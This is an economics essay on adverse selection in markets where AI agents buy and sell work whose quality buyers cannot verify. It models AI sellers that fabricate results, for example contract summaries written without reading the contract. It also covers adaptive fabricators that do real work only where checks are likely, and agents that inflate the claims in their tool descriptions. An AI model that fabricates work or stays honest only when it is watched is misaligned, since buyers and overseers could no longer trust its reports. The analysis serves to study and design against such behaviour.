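# Adverse selection in AI-mediated markets where quality cannot be verified

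## Markets in which the buyer cannot check the work

Adverse selection occurs when hidden differences in quality cause worse goods or sellers to make up a larger share of a market. Economists usually explain it with insurance or used cars, where one side knows something about the risk or the car that the other does not. The same problem arises in AI-mediated markets, where AI systems act as buyers or sellers, or produce the work or the messages that buyers rely on to decide. An AI system can often write a convincing account of work it never did, for much less than the work would cost. If buyers accept whatever looks right, a seller that invents its results can charge less than one that does the work.

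### A contract summary

*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) gives an invented but ordinary example. A planning agent, an AI system with a contract review to deliver, splits up the job and searches a registry for help. It hires an agent that advertises the right skill to summarise the indemnification clauses, which settle who covers whose losses. A few seconds later a clean, well-organised summary comes back, and the planner puts it into the review. The summary is wrong because the hired agent runs on a small, cheap model that writes fluent legal prose but does not reliably keep track of which party indemnifies which. Nothing crashes or times out, so the planner has no sign of the error.

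Mittal's seller is honest. It did the task but overrates its own skill. Suppose instead that the seller never opened the contract and wrote the summary from what such clauses usually say. The planner would receive much the same text. The small model's summary, though bad, is genuine work, which means output produced by doing the task as described, whether or not the result is perfect. The other summary is fabricated work, which means output or claims presented as the result of work that the seller did not do, or facts that do not hold. The fabricated summary might be more accurate, since many such clauses follow standard wording and a good guess will sometimes be right. The planner can judge only plausibility, which is how correct the output looks without an independent check.

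*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) lists three obstacles to checking how a hired agent reached its answer. The planner cannot see what the agent has read, because the two do not share a context window (the limited stretch of text that a language model can take into account at once). The planner generally cannot see the model's parameters either, and would struggle to interpret them if it could. Finally, the agent typically composes its explanation after it has reached the answer. The planner could demand logs, but unless a third party keeps them, a seller prepared to invent a summary can invent a log too. The planner could also read the clauses itself, but it would then be doing the job it wanted to hand over.

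### Bad sellers and idle sellers

The bad summary could have two causes. The planner may have picked a seller that was never going to do well, which is where adverse selection starts. Or it may have picked a capable seller that took the money and skipped the reading because the buyer could not observe its effort, which is moral hazard. Rauba and colleagues separate the two by timing. Adverse selection depends on information the seller holds before the buyer delegates the task, while moral hazard depends on what the seller does afterwards. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction, following the economist Bengt Holmström, whose work on teams showed why members put in too little effort when each bears the full burden of its own effort but receives only a share of the return.

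Adverse selection and moral hazard are hard to tell apart in a market where sellers can fake their work. Suppose a seller charges ten cents to summarize a contract, reading the contract costs six cents in computing, and inventing a summary costs one. A fabricating seller can cut its price to five cents and still make four cents a job, while a genuine seller at that price loses a cent. If planners cannot tell the summaries apart, fabricators win more of the sales, which is adverse selection. But a genuine seller may instead stay in the market and stop reading the contracts, which is moral hazard. A count of fabricated summaries would not show whether fabricators had replaced honest sellers or honest sellers had begun to fabricate. Mittal's model, which builds on George Akerlof's 1970 account of the used-car market, allows reliable sellers either to leave or to stop paying for reliability.

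Effort is even harder to distinguish from a fixed trait when the seller is software. A human worker who shirks makes that choice each day, whereas the operator of an AI seller can decide once, through its instructions or its choice of model, that it will skip the reading on every job. For a planner browsing the registry a month later, that decision about effort is a fixed trait of the seller.

The distinction between a weak seller and an idle one still matters because the remedies differ. The planner can test for a weak seller with a clause whose correct summary it already knows. But a capable seller can pass that test and fake the next job, and Mittal points out that a provider can also swap the model behind an unchanged advertisement. The usual remedy for idleness is to pay by results. Rauba and colleagues illustrate it with a gold mine whose owner cannot see how hard the miner digs. Hard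 work raises the chance of a rich find from one third to two thirds, and since the owner can see the gold, a large enough bonus on rich finds makes hard work worthwhile for the miner. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) applies this reasoning to an AI seller that privately chooses which model to run and how many tokens (units of text the model processes) to use. Its main model assumes that verifying the answer costs the buyer nothing, and it leaves tasks without a known right answer to later work. The planner cannot readily judge the contract summary as the mine owner judges the gold, so it has little to base payment on.

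### When the buyer learns the quality

Economists sort goods by when buyers learn their quality. Phillip Nelson's 1970 classification included search goods and experience goods. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives clothes as an example of a search good, since buyers can inspect them in the shop, and wine as an example of an experience good, since buyers learn its quality only after purchase. In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni added the credence good, a good or service whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. Their typical example was repair work, according to *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006).

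Some of the literature on credence goods covers buyers who also do not know what they need, such as a car owner who does not know which repair the car requires. The planner knows that it needs a faithful summary but cannot tell whether it got one.

AI work can be classified by whether the buyer learns its quality before or after acceptance time, which is when the buyer commits to pay for or use a piece of work. Buyers learn the quality of a search good before acceptance and of an experience good afterward, but they never learn the quality of a credence good. Visibility measures this as the probability that the buyer knows the true quality of a particular piece of work at acceptance time.

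Code that comes with tests is close to a search good, because the buyer can run the tests before accepting it. This holds only for the behaviour that the tests cover, and it holds better if the seller did not write them. A bug that the tests miss may surface in use, and a security flaw may never surface. A sales forecast is an experience good. The buyer can compare it with actual sales at the end of the quarter, but by then the buyer has acted on it, and one outcome is weak evidence about the skill of a forecaster who put the odds at 70%. The legal summary is close to a credence good, because its errors come to light if the parties dispute an indemnity, which never happens with many contracts.

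These classifications depend on the buyer as well as the work. The summary is a search good for a lawyer who can spend an afternoon checking it.

Information is also hard to sell because a buyer has to see it to know what it is worth, but a seller that shows it has given it away. Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues (2024) call this the buyer's inspection paradox in *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets*. They built a simulated marketplace in which language models trade information on behalf of others. Their idea is that an AI buyer, unlike a person, can inspect information before deciding whether to buy it, then forget whatever it does not buy. This would be of limited help to the planner, because the planner could read the whole summary before paying and still learn only how plausible it was.

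### Seller, buyer and writer

AI systems play three roles in these markets. In the contract sale, one AI system is the seller, and fabrication is profitable because the system can produce plausible text at low cost.

In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect AI buyers to help in markets such as used cars and legal services by monitoring many sources and cross-checking them for discrepancies, making quality more visible. But Mittal observes that agents built from similar data and instructions often make the same errors on the same tasks, so an AI buyer may be convinced by the very mistakes an AI seller makes. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built *Magentic Marketplace*, an open-source environment for studying markets where agents handle both the product search and the transaction.

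An agent can also be both buyer and seller, as when a hired summariser passes part of the job to another agent. Errors then accumulate, and Mittal calculates that a chain of three agents, each right 85% of the time with independent errors, delivers a correct result only about 61% of the time.

In the remaining role, an AI system writes messages for a human seller, and a human buyer decides based on them. The goods may be no worse than before, but the buyer has more trouble telling them apart. Tailoring a cover letter used to take some effort, so an employer could learn something about an applicant from a tailored letter. Shahidi and colleagues warn that easily produced tailored letters may flood employers with applications and make it harder to pick the right candidate. Advertising raises a similar worry about claims that overstate a product. Mehta, Nichols and colleagues (2025), in *Market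 Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI*, studied deceptive advertising by AI agents with 250 human participants over about 5,000 rounds of sales.

The roles need separate treatment because a result about one may not apply to another. For example, an experiment in which people read AI-written advertisements provides little evidence about whether those advertisements would mislead an AI buyer.

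### How agents find and pay each other in 2026

Much of the infrastructure for a sale like the planner's already exists. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), introduced by Anthropic, a server lists the tools that an agent may call. Under Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), an agent publishes a card that lists its skills. A buyer can learn from either listing how to make a request, but according to Mittal, neither has a field for how often the result is correct, what evidence supports that claim, or when someone last checked it. The buyer therefore sees the same advertisement from a careful seller as from an overconfident one.

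Public registries are meant to supply the missing history. ERC-8004 (also written EIP-8004) is a standard for registering agents on blockchains, with one registry for identities and another for feedback. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) notes that the standard records feedback but leaves users to turn it into a judgement. In *The Web4 Agent Economy*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) counted 386,665 registered identities and 527,270 feedback records in August 2026. The BNB Smart Chain network held 62% of the identities but 2% of the feedback, while the Base network held about 10% of the identities and 79% of the feedback. A planner that looks up a seller in the registries will often find an identity with no feedback. Many registrations may not be working agents, since *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) cites research that found a large number of placeholders.

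Many agents pay through a protocol called x402. The seller's server answers a request with its terms, the buyer's agent returns a signed authorisation, and the server reports the settlement (Agentic AI Foundation, *402 Payment Required*, 2026). Jin and colleagues found 11.64 million such payments on the Base blockchain in 30 days, from 16,892 buyer addresses to 84,314 seller addresses. The address counts do not show how many AI agents took part. The average payment was 5.5 cents, which leaves little money for an independent check of each purchase.

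Larger firms are still testing agent payments. *Mastercard opens early access to AI agent payments* (The Block, 2026) describes a demonstration in which an agent prepared a sample campaign for a protein bar within a budget that a marketing agency had approved. The agent made nine payments to two providers for eight images and some social media research. Anyone at the agency could judge the images by looking at them, but the research, like the contract summary, is much harder to check.

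In that demonstration, the merchant verified the agent's signed payment voucher before delivering anything. Jin and colleagues report that developers fix payment faults by blocking delivery until settlement succeeds. Both practices protect sellers from buyers who do not pay, but they also make the buyer commit its money before it can judge whether the work is even plausible. The buyer can then decide only whether to use what arrives.

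### The quality gap and three conditions

The quality gap measures how much harm hidden quality does. It is the mean true quality traded when quality is visible, minus the mean when it is hidden, all else equal. Suppose that planners who can check their purchases end up with 90 correct summaries in every hundred they accept, and planners who cannot check end up with 70. The gap in the share correct is 20 percentage points. If the planners who could check also paid more or had easier contracts, the 20 points would include the effects of those differences too.

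Few studies measure adverse selection in exactly these markets, and their figures cannot be converted into one another because they measure different things. Some score the true quality of the work, which requires someone who can check it against its source, such as the contract a seller was hired to summarize. Others report buyer welfare, the value of the work to the buyer minus the price, which can hold steady while quality falls if suspicious buyers pay less. Counts of fabricated work sold include guesses that happened to be correct and omit honest summaries that were wrong. Hiring data can show that worse sellers are winning, but not how much worse the work became.

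How wide the gap grows depends partly on how much bad work the buyer can detect when accepting it. A planner with a lawyer on call, for example, will stop some bad summaries before they reach the review. The gap also depends on whether fabricators adapt. A non-adaptive fabricator fabricates at a fixed rate, so a buyer that discovers the rate can offer a lower price or go elsewhere. An adaptive fabricator changes when, how or how much it fabricates in response to checks, sales and reputation. It might read the short contracts, which a planner could easily check, and invent the summaries of the long ones.

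The remaining condition is the time horizon, meaning how many future sales a seller expects and how much it values them. (AI researchers also use the term for the length of task that a model can complete.) The average seller address in the data of Jin and colleagues received about 138 payments in the month, so many sellers may have business worth protecting. The risk of losing that business deters cheating only if buyers can recognise the seller next time and eventually find out that it cheated. With a credence good, the buyer may never find out, however long they trade.

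## Theory of a single sale: when fabricated work drives out genuine work

A buyer that cannot judge a particular piece of work may still know the average quality of such work. Akerlof (1970) showed in *The Market for "Lemons"* that good sellers can leave a market even when every buyer knows this average and acts sensibly on it.

### Akerlof's used cars

In Akerlof's example, one group of people owns all the cars, whose quality, q, is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at q, and a member of the other group would value it at 1.5q, so every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. If everyone could see quality, and the buyers had enough money, every car would be sold. But the buyers know only the average quality of the cars on offer at a given price.

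At any price p up to 2, owners offer only the cars worth less than p to them, so the cars on offer range in value from 0 to p and average p/2. A buyer values a car of that average quality at 1.5 × p/2, or 0.75p, which is less than the price, so no cars sell. At prices above 2, every owner offers to sell, but the average car is worth only 1.5 to a buyer, which is still below the price.

Akerlof looks for a price at which supply meets demand and finds none, but it may help to picture the market unravelling in steps. Buyers first offer 1.5, the value to them of the average car. Owners of cars better than 1.5 withdraw, the average quality falls to 0.75, and buyers cut their offer to 1.125. Owners keep withdrawing, and each offer is three quarters of the one before.

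The average car would have been worth half a unit more to a buyer than to its owner, and all of that gain is lost. Akerlof concludes that the cost of dishonesty includes the honest business it drives away as well as the money that victims lose. One of his examples is close to fabricated work. Shoppers in Indian bazaars had to pick stones out of their rice because sellers had deliberately added stones of the same colour and shape as the grains.

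The collapse is total only because of the numbers Akerlof chose. *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper for that year's Nobel prize in economics, has a simpler version with two qualities. Good sellers leave if a good unit is worth more to them than an average unit is worth to buyers. Suppose a genuine contract summary costs 6 cents to produce and is worth 12 cents to a planning agent, while a fabricated one is worth nothing. If a fifth of the summaries are fabricated, the average summary is worth 9.6 cents and sellers of genuine summaries can stay. If more than half are fabricated, the average is worth less than 6 cents and those sellers leave.

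Most of the differences between contract summaries and used cars make the problem worse. Akerlof's market has a fixed number of bad cars, whereas a fabricator can write as many summaries as planners will take. An AI seller also chooses on every job whether to read the contract, while a car's owner cannot change the car's quality. Akerlof's buyers know the average quality, which protects them from overpaying. Planners that never find out whether their summaries were right may not know the average, so they can keep paying a good price for bad work.

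That last difference affects what a quality gap can measure. When a market collapses completely, there is no traded work to average, so the gap is undefined even though the loss is as large as it can be. The gap is large when buyers keep paying for fabrications, although trade looks healthy.

### Why some markets decline faster than others

Two markets with the same average quality can have very different prospects. *Adverse Selection with Quality Variance* (Zhang, Zhou and Sun, 2026) models the unravelling as a series of rounds. In each round, buyers will pay up to a fixed multiple, called the payment rate, of the current average quality. Sellers whose goods are worth more than this limit leave, and buyers then recalculate the average for the goods that remain.

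The table applies this process to three invented markets. In each market, quality is evenly spread with an average of 1, and the payment rate is 1.5, as in Akerlof's example.

| Quality runs from | Average at start | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.4 to 1.6 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 0 to 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0 |

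In the narrowest market, buyers will pay up to 1.5 and the best good is worth 1.2, so nobody leaves. In the market that runs from 0.4 to 1.6, the best sellers leave over several rounds until the remaining goods average 0.8 and buyers will pay at most 1.2. The widest market is Akerlof's, and it unravels completely.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the fall in one round is always smaller than the variance of quality (the average squared distance from the mean) divided by the amount by which the buyers' limit exceeds the mean. In the widest market, this bound is 0.67 for the first round, while the actual fall is 0.25. A large variance therefore allows a fast decline but does not guarantee one.

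The effect of variation in quality depends on whether it comes from a few terrible sellers or a few excellent ones. Suppose 90% of sellers in one market offer quality 1.1 and the rest offer 0.1, while in another 90% offer 0.9 and the rest offer 1.9. Both markets have a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.09. At a payment rate of 1.5, every seller stays in the first market, but the excellent sellers leave the second at once. On this account, a handful of fabricators among competent sellers does less immediate damage than one might fear, while an unusually careful seller in a mediocre market is at risk of being driven out from the start.

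The outcome also depends on the lowest quality on sale. Zhang and colleagues find that, close to this floor, a market whose floor is above zero can settle above it if buyers pay anything more than the average. If quality can fall to zero, buyers must be willing to pay more than twice the average, or the market collapses completely. Akerlof's market disappears because his buyers pay only one and a half times the average. In a numerical comparison of two markets with the same starting mean (1.60) and floor (1), the one with the wider spread settles at a lower quality.

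Open registries of AI agents probably resemble the wide markets more than the narrow ones. Mittal points out that the agents in them run on models and surrounding software that vary enormously in reliability. A minimum standard would help, but whoever enforced it would have to recognise a fabricated summary, which is the problem the planner already has.

### Accepting work because it looks right

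Unlike Akerlof's buyers, who learn nothing from looking at an individual car, a planner checks the summary it receives and may reject it if something seems off. A small model with illustrative numbers shows how much difference this makes.

As before, the price is 10 cents, and a summary costs 6 cents to produce genuinely and 1 cent to fabricate. The planner pays only for summaries it accepts. It accepts a genuine summary with probability a and a fabricated one with probability b. Let a be 0.8 and b be 0.9, so fabricated summaries look slightly better than genuine ones.

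Fabricated work can look better than genuine work because a fabricator can write what the planner expects to see, while a genuine summary has to report whatever is in the contract, including clauses that are ambiguous or contradict each other. *AI and the Market for Signals* (Cetemen and Ozdenoren, 2026) cites a field experiment at a UK university in which examiners missed 94% of exam answers written by AI and gave them marks half a grade boundary above those of real students. Those answers may well have been correct, so the experiment shows that imitations can pass more often than genuine work, but not that false content can. In the simulated market of *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026), buyers prefer listings with more desirable attributes, which makes inventing attributes attractive in the short term. *Toolflation* (2026) describes AI sellers that expanded the claims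 in their tool descriptions when told only to get the tools chosen more often.

Suppose fabrications make up half of the summaries on offer. Of every 100 offers, the planner accepts 45 of the 50 fabricated ones and 40 of the 50 genuine ones. Fabrications are therefore 45 of the 85 accepted summaries, or 53%. The planner's poor judgement has raised their share by only three percentage points. More generally, the acceptance step multiplies the ratio of fabricated to genuine work by b/a, which is 1.125 here.

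Profit has a much larger effect. A genuine seller earns 0.8 × 10 − 6 = 2 cents per attempt, while a fabricator earns 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 cents. The lower cost of fabrication accounts for 5 cents of the 6-cent difference, and its better appearance accounts for the other cent. Genuine sellers can switch to fabrication, or fabricators can use their higher profits to expand.

To compare the two effects, suppose sellers expand in proportion to their profits. The ratio of fabricated to genuine offers then quadruples each round, so fabrications rise from 50% of offers to 80% after one round and 94% after two. If sellers instead expanded in proportion to the number of summaries planners accepted, fabrications would take 19 rounds to pass 90%. Real sellers would not follow either rule exactly, but the comparison suggests that measuring only how often buyers are fooled will miss most of the mechanism.

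The changing mix also makes the planner's judgement matter more. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) uses the same algebra for AI systems that generate possible discoveries, check them and learn from the ones that pass. As new discoveries become rare, a fixed rate of false acceptances means that a growing share of the accepted results are invalid. The same happens with summaries, even if the planner has much better judgement and accepts 80% of genuine summaries and only 5% of fabricated ones. When half the offers are fabrications, they make up about 6% of what it accepts. When 95% of the offers are fabrications, they make up 54%, which leaves the planner about as badly off as one with poor judgement when half the offers are fabrications.

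So far the price has stayed at 10 cents. If a genuine summary is worth 12 cents to the planner and a fabricated one is worth nothing, an accepted summary from the original even mix is worth only about 5.6 cents on average. Planners that account for this will pay less. But a genuine seller whose work passes 80% of the time needs at least 7.5 cents to cover its costs, so it leaves, and Akerlof's argument then applies. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) describes a similar loop for work that takes people years to learn, in which producers with high costs leave and the common reward falls further.

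### How much visibility genuine work needs

Visibility, v, is the probability that the planner knows a summary's true quality. So far v has been zero; now let it be positive. If the planner knows the quality, it accepts genuine work and rejects fabricated work, and otherwise it judges by plausibility as before. It therefore accepts a genuine summary with probability v + (1 − v)a and a fabricated one with probability (1 − v)b.

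Multiplying each probability by the price and subtracting the cost gives the profit from each kind of work. Genuine work pays at least as well as fabrication when

v + (1 − v)(a − b) ≥ (cost of genuine work − cost of fabrication) / price.

The left side is how much more often the planner accepts genuine work than fabricated work, and the right side is the saving from fabrication as a fraction of the price. In the example, fabrication saves 5 cents on a 10-cent price, so the right side is 0.5. If genuine and fabricated summaries look equally good, the planner must know the truth at least half the time for genuine work to earn as much as fabrication. With a at 0.8 and b at 0.9, that minimum rises to about 0.55, where both kinds of seller earn about 3.1 cents per attempt.

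In this example, a genuine seller makes money at every level of visibility, even zero, so low visibility need not drive genuine sellers out directly as long as the price holds. But low visibility does give them a reason to stop reading the contracts, which is moral hazard. It also gives existing fabricators more money to expand, which leads to adverse selection.

Price competition raises the required visibility, because a fabricator that the planner catches forfeits a smaller payment. Visibility of 0.32 is enough at 20 cents a summary, but at 7.5 cents it must be 0.70. If planners react to bad experiences by paying less, the remaining sellers have more reason to fabricate.

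Falling computing costs could ease the problem. If reading the contract cost 2 cents instead of 6, visibility of 0.18 would be enough to sustain genuine work. But visibility may fall at the same time. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the cost of automating work is falling faster than the cost of verifying it, so people can generate more and more output that they cannot cheaply check. Whether genuine work becomes easier or harder to sustain depends on which change is larger, and this could easily differ between code and legal summaries.

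The condition assumes that genuine work is always right and fabricated work is always wrong, but careful sellers make mistakes and fabricators sometimes guess correctly. Suppose that 90% of genuine summaries and 20% of fabricated ones are right, and that a planner that can see the truth accepts whatever is right. Visibility then helps genuine sellers less, and the required visibility rises from 0.55 to 0.75. If guesses were right more than 40% of the time, fabrication would pay better even under full visibility. A planner that could see every error would lose little, since it could reject the bad guesses and ask again, but one that could see only some errors would be worse off than the simpler condition suggests.

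The planner must also learn the truth before it pays. When payment comes before delivery, as in many purchases over the x402 protocol, the planner pays full price for every summary. In a single sale, the fabricator then makes 9 cents and the genuine seller makes 4, however quickly the planner discovers the fabrication. Only refunds or the prospect of later sales could change that.

Other models also treat information as a matter of degree. *A Markovian Model Market* (2009) varies the information gap between buyers and sellers continuously and finds two regimes. Whether good and bad products can coexist depends on how well buyers perceive quality and how much they value it. In *An attention economy model of co-evolution between content quality and audience selectivity* (2026), high quality lasts only if audiences can recognize it and producing it is worth the effort. These two requirements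 correspond roughly to the two sides of the condition above.

However, more visibility can leave some buyers worse off. *The (Mis)use of Information in Decentralised Markets* (2025) shows that a market with better-informed buyers can be less efficient because of adverse selection. The model of plausibility illustrates how this might happen if sellers can offer rejected work to someone else, as they could with a general market report. Suppose half the reports are fabrications and the first buyers to see them have visibility of 0.5. These buyers reject 55% of the fabricated reports and 10% of the genuine ones, so fabrications make up about 85% of the rejected reports. A later buyer who cannot check the reports faces a much worse selection than if the first buyers had also been guessing.

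We have treated visibility as fixed here, but buyers can often raise it by paying for a check, and sellers will take that into account.

### Advertised skill

A planner has to choose a seller before it can look at any summary, and Mittal's model deals with this choice. Sellers are either reliable or unreliable, and each knows which it is. Buyers see only an advertisement. A seller earns more when buyers believe it is more reliable, through either a higher fee or more work. Advertising is free, nobody verifies it, and any seller can make any claim. Sellers maximise profit, and buyers draw the correct statistical inference from what they see.

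Under these assumptions, advertisements cannot carry any information. If an advertisement convinced buyers that a seller was better than average, every seller with a less convincing one could copy it for free and earn more, so buyers would stop believing it. The only stable outcome is a pooling equilibrium, in which buyers treat all sellers alike. If half the sellers are right 92% of the time and the others 55% of the time, buyers expect each seller to be right 73.5% of the time.

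Mittal shows that pooling drives out reliable sellers only if the pooled payment is less than they could earn elsewhere. Buyers then face only unreliable sellers. When sellers can choose whether to become reliable, none of them invests in doing so. Each seller is too small to affect the average, so buyers pay it the same whether or not it invests, and it would not recover the cost.

This result holds even if reliability costs a hundredth of a cent, because Mittal assumes that a seller benefits from reliability only through what buyers believe about it, and that buyers never learn anything about an individual seller. If quality were even slightly visible to buyers, good work would bring some return, and a small enough investment in reliability would be worthwhile. Mittal's low-trust outcome is best read as the limiting case in which v is zero and fabrications look as good as genuine work.

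The market can avoid this outcome if sellers can obtain a credential, for instance by passing a test whose answers the buyer already knows. Let g be the extra earnings from a reputation for reliability. A reliable seller can get the credential at cost c_H, while an unreliable one must pay an additional c to fake it. Mittal proves that a separating equilibrium, in which only reliable sellers hold the credential and buyers can tell them apart, exists when c_H ≤ g and c > g − c_H. These conditions mean that the credential costs a reliable seller no more than g and an unreliable seller more than g. If g is 37 and the test costs a reliable seller 10, an unreliable seller must have to pay more than 27 on top of that to fake the credential.

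The reasoning goes back to Michael Spence's work on education in the 1970s. As the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explains, a degree can reveal a worker's productivity even if studying teaches nothing useful, provided the degree costs productive workers sufficiently less than it costs others. Spence also found equilibria in which nobody pursues education because employers attach no meaning to it. Mittal's model has such equilibria too, but he sets them aside with a standard refinement, because buyers should realise that only a reliable seller would gain by seeking the credential.

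A signal can survive cheap imitation. In the model of Cetemen and Ozdenoren, workers can buy AI output and submit it as their own, and employers cannot tell the difference. Even so, in one equilibrium employers correctly infer every worker's ability from how much each submits. Less able workers buy some or all of their output, while the most able buy nothing and, unless AI is very cheap, work harder than before to stay ahead. The signal survives because AI output has a price and abler workers produce more with the same effort. In education, where the submitted work has no value of its own, the advantage of standing out disappears as that price approaches zero, which leaves the market in the same position as with Mittal's free advertisements. A seller of contract summaries also has less room to stand out than these workers do, because the planner wants only one summary.

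A credential does little to screen out a capable seller that passes the test honestly and then fabricates the paid work. The test costs this seller no more than it costs a genuine one, so c is zero and no price for the credential will separate the two. In the model, credentials therefore screen out incompetent sellers, but they screen out fabricators only where those sellers are also incompetent or where buyers hide tests in the paid work.

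Mittal illustrates the model with a simulation, averaging results over 24 random seeds. Sellers who invest in reliability have a reliability of 0.92, and those who don't have 0.55. Half the sellers start out reliable, and each repeatedly chooses whether to invest and what to advertise, based on what is most profitable at that moment. When buyers take advertisements at face value, nearly all sellers stop investing within a few rounds and buyers get correct work 55% of the time. When faking the credential costs one and a half times what it gains, about 58% of sellers invest, and buyers get correct work close to 92% of the time because they avoid the other sellers. Overclaiming is the norm until the cost of faking exceeds the gain, when it abruptly drops to almost none.

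The contrast is largest for chains of five agents that each pass work to the next. Such a chain is right about 5% of the time in the low-trust market and more than 80% of the time with the credential. But the chain with the credential also has a check at every step that catches half of all errors. By Mittal's formula, adding those checks to the low-trust market would raise a chain's accuracy to about 28%, and having reliable sellers without checks would raise it to about 66%. The credential therefore accounts for much of the improvement, but less than the difference between 5% and 80% implies.

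Mittal says explicitly that the simulation illustrates the model and does not test it. He used no language model, chose the reliabilities himself, and gave the program direct access to which answers were correct. The market flips exactly at the theorem's threshold, which shows that the code follows the theorem.

### When hidden quality makes no difference

These models also imply cases in which hiding quality should produce no gap, or hardly any.

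The clearest case is work that costs as much to fake as to do, such as a short translation, because producing a convincing French sentence usually involves most of the work of translating the original. Fabrication then saves nothing, so the right side of the visibility condition is zero, and genuine work pays at least as well as fabricated work whenever it looks at least as good. If fabricated work looks better, as in the example with a at 0.8 and b at 0.9, genuine sellers still need visibility of about 0.09.

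There is also no gap if buyers would accept the same work whether or not they could see its quality. A planner that always takes the cheapest offer, or accepts any text that fills a required section, will buy the same summaries at the same price either way, so sellers face the same incentives. The quality may be terrible, but hiding it is not the cause, and showing it to these buyers would not improve it. In any experiment with AI buyers, it is worth checking whether they use the quality information they receive, since they may ignore it.

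Finally, sellers may do the work regardless of profit. The 6-cent advantage of fabrication has no effect on a seller that would never fabricate, so a market of only such sellers has no fabricated work, although it can still have work of Mittal's honest and overconfident kinds. A mixed market is less secure. At a fixed price of 10 cents, honest sellers cover their costs and can stay, but fabricators earn four times as much per attempt and can expand. If planners then lower their price to match the average quality they receive, the honest sellers are the ones who lose money.

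## Theory of inspection: when a buyer pays to check before accepting

A planner can pay to have a summary checked before accepting it. The amount a planner should spend on checking depends on how many sellers fabricate summaries, which in turn depends on how often planners check.

### How often to check

As before, a summary sells for 10 cents and costs 6 cents to produce genuinely or 1 cent to fabricate. It is worth 12 cents to the planner if it is genuine and nothing if it is fabricated. Now suppose that before accepting a summary, the planner can spend 1 cent on an inspection that always reveals whether it is genuine. If the planner skips the inspection, it accepts whatever arrives and loses 10 cents if the summary is fabricated.

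A genuine seller earns 4 cents whether or not the planner inspects. A fabricator earns 9 cents if the planner does not inspect and loses 1 cent if it does. When planners inspect half the time, fabricators average 4 cents, the same as genuine sellers. This inspection rate equals the visibility threshold for a single sale when summaries look equally good. Inspecting costs the planner 1 cent and saves it 10 cents if the summary is fabricated, so it is worthwhile only if more than 10% of summaries are fabricated.

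If every summary were genuine, planners would have no reason to pay for inspections. Sellers could then earn 9 cents by fabricating, so fabrications would spread. Once more than 10% of summaries were fabricated, planners would inspect everything and fabricators would lose money. The only equilibrium is a mixed one, in which planners inspect half the time, 10% of summaries are fabricated, and neither side can gain by changing its behaviour.

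Planners accept half the fabrications, and these make up about 5% of all accepted summaries, so the quality gap in the share correct is about 5 percentage points. The planner's average gain falls further, from 2 cents per summary offered to 0.8 cents. Of the 1.2 cents lost, 0.5 is spent on inspections and 0.5 on fabrications that the planner paid for. The other 0.2 is the gain the planner would have made if genuine summaries had arrived in place of the fabrications.

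The 10% could mean that every seller fabricates one job in ten, or that a tenth of sellers fabricate every job. Either way, the equilibrium depends on sellers responding to inspection. If fabricators that didn't respond supplied a fixed 5% of summaries, planners would never inspect and would accept every fabricated summary. If they supplied 20%, planners would inspect every summary and reject the fabricated ones. Planners would therefore accept fewer fabricated summaries in the market with more fabricators, but they would be worse off because they would have to pay for the inspections.

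### When inspection gets dearer

The table shows what happens as the cost of an inspection rises and everything else stays the same.

| Inspection cost (cents) | Fabricated share of offers | Fabricated share of accepted work | Planner's gain per offer (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.5% | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 5% | 2.6% | 1.4 |
| 1 | 10% | 5.3% | 0.8 |
| 1.5 | 15% | 8.1% | 0.2 |
| 2 | no trade | no trade | 0 |

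Planners inspect half the time in each of the first four rows, because the rate of inspection that keeps sellers indifferent depends only on the price and the sellers' costs. The fabricated share equals the planner's inspection cost divided by its loss from accepting a fabrication.

Fining fabricators can therefore increase the share of accepted work that is fabricated. Suppose a fabricator that the planner catches must pay a fine of 10 cents. Planners then need to inspect only a quarter of the time, so they inspect less. Fabrications remain at 10% of offers, but more get through, and they rise to nearly 8% of accepted work. A penalty on the buyer works better. If accepting a fabrication cost the planner 100 cents instead of 10, fabrications would fall to 1% of offers.

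Trade stops when an inspection costs more than about 1.67 cents. Planners that buy without checking break even when one summary in six is fabricated, and would rather not buy if the share is higher. Above that cost, an inspection costs more than it saves whenever the share is one in six or lower, so nobody inspects. Every seller then fabricates, and planners that realise this stop buying.

A planner could do better if it committed to inspecting slightly more than half the time, whatever it found. All sellers would then do genuine work, and the planner would gain about 1.5 cents per summary instead of 0.8. But each inspection would look like a waste of money, since none would find a problem. An operator might be able to write such a rule into an AI buyer's instructions and leave it there, but sellers would have to believe that the rule was in force.

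### The mix of work on offer

Real inspections miss things. The market-selection model in *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* represents this with a number, g, that runs from 0 for an inspection that reveals nothing to 1 for one that is always right. The hidden difference is between work that rests on years of human learning and work that relies mainly on generative tools. Evaluators stop inspecting when g falls below a threshold:

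g* ≈ cost of inspection / difference in value between the two kinds of work.

For the contract summaries, where inspection costs 1 cent and the difference in value is 12 cents, the threshold is about 0.08. That seems far too low, since even a perfect inspection barely pays for itself when 10% of summaries are fabricated. The simple threshold is this low because it ignores the mix of work on offer. The paper's appendix multiplies the benefit of inspection by a further term for the mix, but does not specify its form and sets it to 1 for comparisons between fields.

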